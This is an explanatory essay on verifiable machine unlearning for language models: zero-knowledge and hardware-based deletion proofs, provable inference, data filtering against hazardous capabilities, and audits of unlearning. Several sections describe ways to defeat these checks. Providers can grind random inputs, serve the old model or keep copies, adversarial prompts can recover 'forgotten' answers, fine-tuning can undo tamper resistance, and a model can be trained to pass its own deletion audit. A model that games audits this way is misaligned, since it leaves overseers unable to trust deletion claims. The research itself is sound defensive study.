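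The verifiable random function needs similar rules. The provider holds the secret key, and *zkUnlearner* does not specify who chooses the input string. If the provider does, it can try many strings until one produces minibatches it likes. The paper also lets the provider generate the random numbers at any time before unlearning, so the provider could generate them before committing to a dataset, then arrange the records to suit them. A safer input would be an unpredictable public value published after the provider has committed to its key and the dataset.

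### Near-duplicates of deleted records

Random sampling does not help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because honest training will sooner or later use it. *zkUnlearner*'s second defence is a similarity check. Before each update, the provider proves for every record $m$ in the minibatch whether its gradient is within a threshold $\xi$ of the gradient of the deleted record $u$:

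$$\|\nabla L(x_m,y_m)-\nabla L(x_u,y_u)\|\le\xi$$

Comparing gradients can reveal records that look different but have the same effect on the model, but it can also flag records whose gradients match by coincidence. In the one-parameter model, records $c$ ($x=3$, $y=4$) and $d$ ($x=1$, $y=4$) both have a gradient of −3 at $w=1$. If $c$'s owner deletes it, the check flags $d$ as a replica. At $w=1.3$, the gradients are −0.3 and −2.7, so a check with a threshold below 2.4 would no longer flag $d$.

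*zkUnlearner* does not settle what should happen to a flagged record. The provider could delete it too, but it may belong to someone else who wants to keep it in the dataset. A malicious user could also upload data resembling other people's records, then request its deletion to force those records out. The check can therefore show that similar information remains, but that information may be there legitimately.

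The benchmarks cover a single training step with up to 50 records, run on a computer with an Intel Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. At 50 records, proving a step took 0.37 seconds for linear regression with four features and 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The trusted setup took 8.9 seconds. Each proof was 192 bytes and took 0.2 seconds to verify.

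Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 1,000 steps of the small network would take about 16 minutes to prove. The similarity check took another 0.62 seconds for linear regression, longer than the training step itself. The timings exclude the verifiable random function. A single protected step is therefore practical on a toy model, but the paper does not measure a complete retraining run.

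### Serving a different model

A provider could delete a record correctly from the committed model and keep answering users with the old one. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem to verifiable inference, the study of how to prove which model produced an output. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) includes it in its definition, which requires the provider to prove first that the original model learned the record, and later that the provider retrained the model correctly and uses the new one for predictions.

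Their design relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of which code it ran. They use Intel's version, SGX, whose protected area is called an enclave. The provider trains the model inside the enclave, so it does not need a SNARK to prove the calculation.

To make retraining faster, the provider splits the data into shards and trains a submodel on each. It adds each shard's data in slices, saving the submodel after every slice. Suppose there are five shards of four slices each. If a user deletes a record in the third slice of one shard, the provider returns to the submodel it saved after the second slice and retrains from there without the record. The other four submodels stay unchanged, and the provider combines the predictions of all five. This is exact unlearning, and earlier work found it 2.45 to 4.63 times faster than retraining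 from scratch. The provider has to store all the intermediate submodels.

A widely used version of SGX gives applications only about 94 MB of memory, so Weng and colleagues store the data and submodels outside the enclave. Inside, they keep a small random value for each submodel, which lets the enclave detect whether the provider has replaced one. The enclave also checks the chain of retrained submodels. The user only has to check that the final submodel matches a new published digest and produces the predictions on a test input. A separate auditor, also using SGX, monitors later predictions.

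Weng and colleagues assume that the hardware works as intended and that users trust Intel's attestation service. They do not address attacks that steal secret keys by observing the processor from outside, such as by monitoring memory access. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, some AI accelerators, not just ordinary processors, can now attest to the software they run.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware, but they require much more computation. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which proves that a particular committed language model produced a given response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service or attacker could secretly substitute another model. A provider that keeps serving its old model after a deletion creates the same problem for the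 user.

With FlashProve, the provider first commits to the model's parameters, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It then produces a separate proof for each response. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them to process each token, a small piece of text. The proving work depends mainly on those 17 billion.

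Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. A proof for 1,024 tokens, the maximum per request, is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Proving used about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary inference, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The provider must batch requests to reach full speed. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes.

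A provider might not need to prove every response. If users could demand proofs after receiving their answers, the provider would have to answer without knowing which responses would be checked. If it used the old model for 1% of requests, checking 300 random responses would catch it about 95% of the time. Proving one response in 100 would add about 72% to the provider's GPU time, while proving every response would multiply it by more than 70.

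FlashProve proves which parameters the provider used, but not how it obtained them. Verifying unlearning would also require proof that the model in FlashProve's commitment is the one in the unlearning protocol. The tests used a version of Maverick that stores each parameter in four bits. A provider that compressed its unlearned model this way would also have to prove the compression step.

The software also needs careful checking. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and to build a slow reference verifier. But according to Pogorelec, the developers do not promise that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match.

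### Keeping a copy

Even if every response comes from the new model, the provider may still have the deleted record or the old model on another disk. Balbás and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning do not prevent this. A SNARK proves that a calculation happened, which doesn't rule out other copies of its inputs.

*zkUnlearner*'s masks make the problem worse because the dataset commitment never changes, so the provider needs the original values, including those of deleted records, to prove later rounds. The similarity check also needs the deleted record to calculate its gradient. A provider following the protocol therefore cannot erase the data while it may still have to produce another proof. When Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol uses retraining, the provider only has to keep a hash of each deleted record and can erase the record itself.

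Proofs of secure erasure have been suggested as a possible addition to verifiable unlearning. In one version, designed for small devices, a verifier sends enough random data to fill the whole memory and then checks that the device still has all of it. If the device passes and the verifier knows the memory's exact size, nothing else can be left there. A cloud company can always have more storage than it declares, so the method does not transfer easily to this setting.

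FHorgEt, the system by Balbás and colleagues, doesn't give any one server readable data. It combines fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without sharing their inputs. A group of servers handles all training, deletion and prediction requests.

At least one server must be honest because otherwise the servers could work together to recover the data. These systems typically split the decryption key so that no server can use it alone. For example, suppose the key is 17, and the servers recover it by adding their shares and keeping only the last two digits. If the shares are 62 and 55, the sum is 117, which gives 17. The server with 62 can't narrow down the key, because any number from 0 to 99 is still possible. Together, the servers can decrypt every copy they kept,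 including data that a user asked them to delete, but an honest server would refuse to take part, leaving the other's copies unreadable.

The basic version of FHorgEt assumes that the servers are "honest-but-curious": they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. This is a weaker threat than the malicious provider in Eisenhofer and colleagues' security game, who may skip the deletion. Balbás and colleagues say that standard techniques can extend their system to servers that don't follow the protocol.

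In prototype tests, FHorgEt added no significant overhead to training with fully homomorphic encryption. But training on encrypted data is already far slower than ordinary training, so a company that now trains on readable data would face a much larger slowdown. It would also have to give up sole control of its data and model, and users would need a reason to believe that the servers' operators won't collude.

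## What proved deletion can do for the safety of large models

The schemes described so far serve people who want their own records removed. AI developers also hope to use unlearning against misuse, by removing a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. For this purpose, they care less about any one record than about what the model can do, whichever documents it learned from.

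*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls privacy deletion the "most viable application" of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data points. Capabilities are harder to remove because a model can rebuild them. A model that has forgotten one chemical synthesis may work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it still knows. Deleting the ordinary chemistry too would make the model much less useful to legitimate users. Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. Security engineers need to understand vulnerabilities to fix them, and a model without that knowledge might introduce them into its own work.

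It is also difficult to verify that a capability is gone, because a model may fail every question in a test and still reach the same answers in another way. To verify that a record was deleted, the protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues only has to establish whether an entry is on a list, but no such list exists for a capability. A provider would first have to name the records that teach the capability, and the proof would cover only those records.

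### Training without the hazardous documents

Suppose a provider named the hazardous documents, retrained without them and proved it. The closest experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered documents out before training instead of deleting them afterwards. Exact unlearning of the same documents should produce much the same model.

They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. To build the filter, they had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

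O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful to a bioweapons programme. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, with no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge.

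The filtered models also resisted learning the removed material through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It soon stopped working when models were fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia articles, but the same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

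Filtering the training data did not help when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract with the question, the filtered models answered well, because they could find in it the facts they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking blocked many of these answers, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A proof of deletion would remain valid in all these cases, since it covers only what went into training.

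The safety benefit also depends on which documents the provider deletes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering has a lasting effect when it covers a whole field of science, but not when it targets a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents. A provider would therefore have to delete a large part of its dataset, and the proof could not show that the provider had found all the unwanted text.

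### Disputes over resistance to fine-tuning

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information explains the resistance to fine-tuning. They use mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If a provider leaves a harmful dataset out of training, and that dataset was drawn independently of the rest, the finished parameters have zero mutual information with it. They prove that zero mutual information does not guarantee slow relearning, and they construct a model that holds no information about the target answers but recovers them in one training step.

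Different sets of parameters can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues used little compute to make such a change to the models O'Brien and colleagues had released. After a short fine-tuning run, the filtered model did about as well on its training questions as the unfiltered one.

They suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance, but their experiment is too small to settle this. It used 293 training steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, and three repetitions. On questions kept out of the fine-tuning, the altered filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, a gap that three runs cannot measure reliably. The mathematical result matters more for verifiable unlearning. Even a perfect proof that a model never used a dataset does not guarantee that teaching it the same material later will take any minimum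 amount of effort.

A provider might make a model more resistant to relearning hazardous material by training against that material than by leaving it out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on filtered data and interleaved steps that raised the loss on unwanted text (medical text, in its tests). At one billion parameters, such a model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained only on filtered data did. But a provider using this method could not prove that the unwanted documents had no influence on the model, because the method depends on their influence.

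### Valid proofs of methods that do not work

Retraining a large language model is so expensive that most providers would propose an approximate unlearning method instead. Since the security theorem holds for any function the parties agree on, a provider could truthfully prove that it ran a method that leaves the information in the model.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested six unlearning methods on a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The researchers first trained the model on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They then used each method to make the model forget two, ten or twenty of those authors.

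Four of the methods change the model's parameters. NPO and SimNPO penalise the answers to be forgotten, AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives, and RMU redirects the model's internal representation of the material. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, only add something to the prompt. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, these two would leave the model's hash unchanged, as would an unlearning function that does nothing.

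The standard score, Forget Quality, measures how closely a model's behaviour on the deleted questions matches that of a model trained without them. A score near 1 is good. With twenty authors to forget, the two prompt-based methods scored 0.001 and 0.006, so Gupta and colleagues continued with the other four. They tried to recover the answers to 40 questions about two forgotten authors, using eight kinds of adversarial prompt:

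| Method | Forget Quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO scored almost perfectly, but its recovery rate was only about 13 percentage points below that of the model with no unlearning. Simply translating the questions into seven other languages revealed far less, about 3% by a different measure.

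The recovery rates are approximate. Another language model judged whether each response leaked the answer, and a human who checked ten responses agreed with it on seven. In two of the three disagreements, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Some correct answers may also have been guesses. One recovered fact was that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that had never seen his biography might well guess. The fairest comparison would be with a model trained without the two authors.

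Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used data that are much harder to guess. They trained a model on the birth years, blood types, social insurance numbers and postcodes of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods. After one of them, the model answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, but an auditor with full access to the model could recover up to 97% of the deleted postcodes. The method had raised the loss so far that the correct characters became the least likely ones, so the auditor could find them at the bottom of the model's ranking.

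Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that some evaluations re-teach the model the information through fine-tuning, which makes unlearning look worse than it is.

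Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test that avoids much of this problem. They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then asked it about others that could not be worked out from those. The model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

### Evidence that the provider computes

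A provider could also offer statistical evidence that its model has changed. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose "auditability" as a standard for unlearning methods. The provider compares how likely the original model $\theta_0$ and the unlearned model $\theta_u$ are to produce a response $y$ to a query $x$:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\left[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_u}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

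Here $A$ is the set of token positions in the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $y_t$. If the original model gives every token a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives it 0.05, the gap $G$ is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Auditability is the chance that a randomly chosen deleted example has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. A value of 1 means the gap separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

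Tiwary and colleagues rated eleven methods on TOFU by this standard and three others:

| Standard | Pass | Partial | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Outsiders cannot detect the deletion | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Forgets the deleted data | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Keeps other knowledge | 1 | 0 | 10 |

No method passed all four. NPO, SimNPO and RMU passed on auditability, although Gupta and colleagues recovered most of the deleted answers after using the same methods on a smaller deletion. A large gap shows that the unlearned model is less likely to give the old answer in its usual way, but the answer may still be recoverable.

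Tiwary and colleagues then add two stages that work with any of the eleven methods. When a method's audit signal is weak, they train the unlearned model further to widen the gap on deleted data, up to a margin of 6. At that margin, the tokens of a deleted answer are on average about 400 times less likely than before. This extra training makes the audit less informative, because the provider has trained the model to do well on it.

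In the second stage, the original model drafts a response, and the system computes the gap for that draft. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and has the original model try again without the rejected words. With both stages, every method matched a retrained model in auditability and resistance to detection, and forgetting came close.

The final system therefore still samples from the original model, which keeps everything it learned from the deleted data. Hu and colleagues point out that methods of this type do not remove the information, since anyone with access to the parameters can recover it. The filter may still protect a user against people who can only query the service. But it is evidence only that the system withholds certain answers, whereas a proof of retraining shows that the model in the new commitment was computed without the record. A provider must keep the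 old model to run this system, and proofs of inference like those from FlashProve would show that the old model is still in use.

### How far proofs reach at scale

Proving that a large language model was retrained without certain documents is far beyond current methods. Kaizen, a 2024 proof system for neural network training, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 104 days. O'Brien and colleagues used that many steps for fine-tuning alone, on much larger models.

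Proofs of approximate unlearning take less computation. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that distributes a model to phones and other devices, where each copy adapts to its owner's private data. If the company later has to remove something from the model, it needs to know that every device has done so. Each device generates a proof, which the company checks without seeing the owner's data or the adapted model.

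The company sends out a mask that zeroes the parameters most closely tied to the deleted data. The device then adjusts its remaining parameters by a fixed formula to limit the damage to its owner's version of the model. This involves no retraining, so there is no choice of minibatches to exploit. For an image classifier, the proof was about 400 MB and took about two hours and less than 0.7 GB of memory. The adjusted classifier recovered about 99% of its accuracy on the owner's data, but a language model with 125 million parameters recovered only about 70% of its original accuracy.

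The proof shows that the device applied the mask and the formula. Maheri and colleagues consider forgetting successful if the model behaves almost like one retrained without the data, but neither side computes that retrained model in practice, so the proof cannot cover the comparison. A developer could use the method to send a safety update to many devices and confirm that they had installed it, but the proof would not show whether the update removed a dangerous capability.

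*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) handles larger models by leaving training out of the proof. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's loss on a text, and the provider commits to the model's parameters. The auditor reveals the texts only after this commitment, so the provider can't tune the model to them. The provider then runs the committed model on the texts and proves the result. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took.

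Liang and colleagues benchmarked each model's main operations as components, using texts of 512 tokens. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second.

Despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's title, such a proof cannot show that a document was absent from training. The loss depends only on the parameters and the text, and the same parameters can come from different datasets. A high loss is not a reliable sign of deletion either. In the one-parameter model, these are the losses on record $a$ after each way of deleting it:

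| Unlearning function | Parameter | Loss on $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.4 | 1.28 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| One loss-raising step | 1.372 | 1.33 |
| No change | 1.52 | 1.10 |

An auditor who demanded a loss of at least 1.3 would accept both approximate methods and reject the only exact one.

An auditor could get more from a comparison. Liang and colleagues' system can prove the difference between a model's losses on two sets of texts, which they suggest as a test of fairness. The auditor could use the deleted texts as one set and similar, newly written texts as the other:

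$$v = L(\theta;\,S_{\text{deleted}})-L(\theta;\,S_{\text{new}})$$

A strongly negative $v$ would suggest that the model still remembers the deleted texts, while a strongly positive $v$ would suggest that the provider had artificially raised the model's loss on them, as in the postcode experiment. A value near zero would be consistent with deletion without proving it. The system lets the auditor set lower and upper limits on the result, so a provider could fail because the result is too low or too high.

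The same system could make Tiwary and colleagues' audit more trustworthy. The audit measures a gap $G$, which is the unlearned model's average loss per token minus the original model's. Liang and colleagues' proofs can compare two committed models, so the auditor would no longer have to trust the provider's arithmetic. A large gap would still not show that the information was gone.

To test for dangerous capabilities, an auditor could keep a set of questions secret until the provider had committed to its model. If the provider then proved that the model had a high loss on the correct answers, the auditor would know that the model did not readily produce them. The provider would have seen the questions by then, so the auditor would need new ones for the next model. To find out whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, the auditor would need either the parameters or a proof that the provider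 had fine-tuned the model properly, which would require proving every training step.
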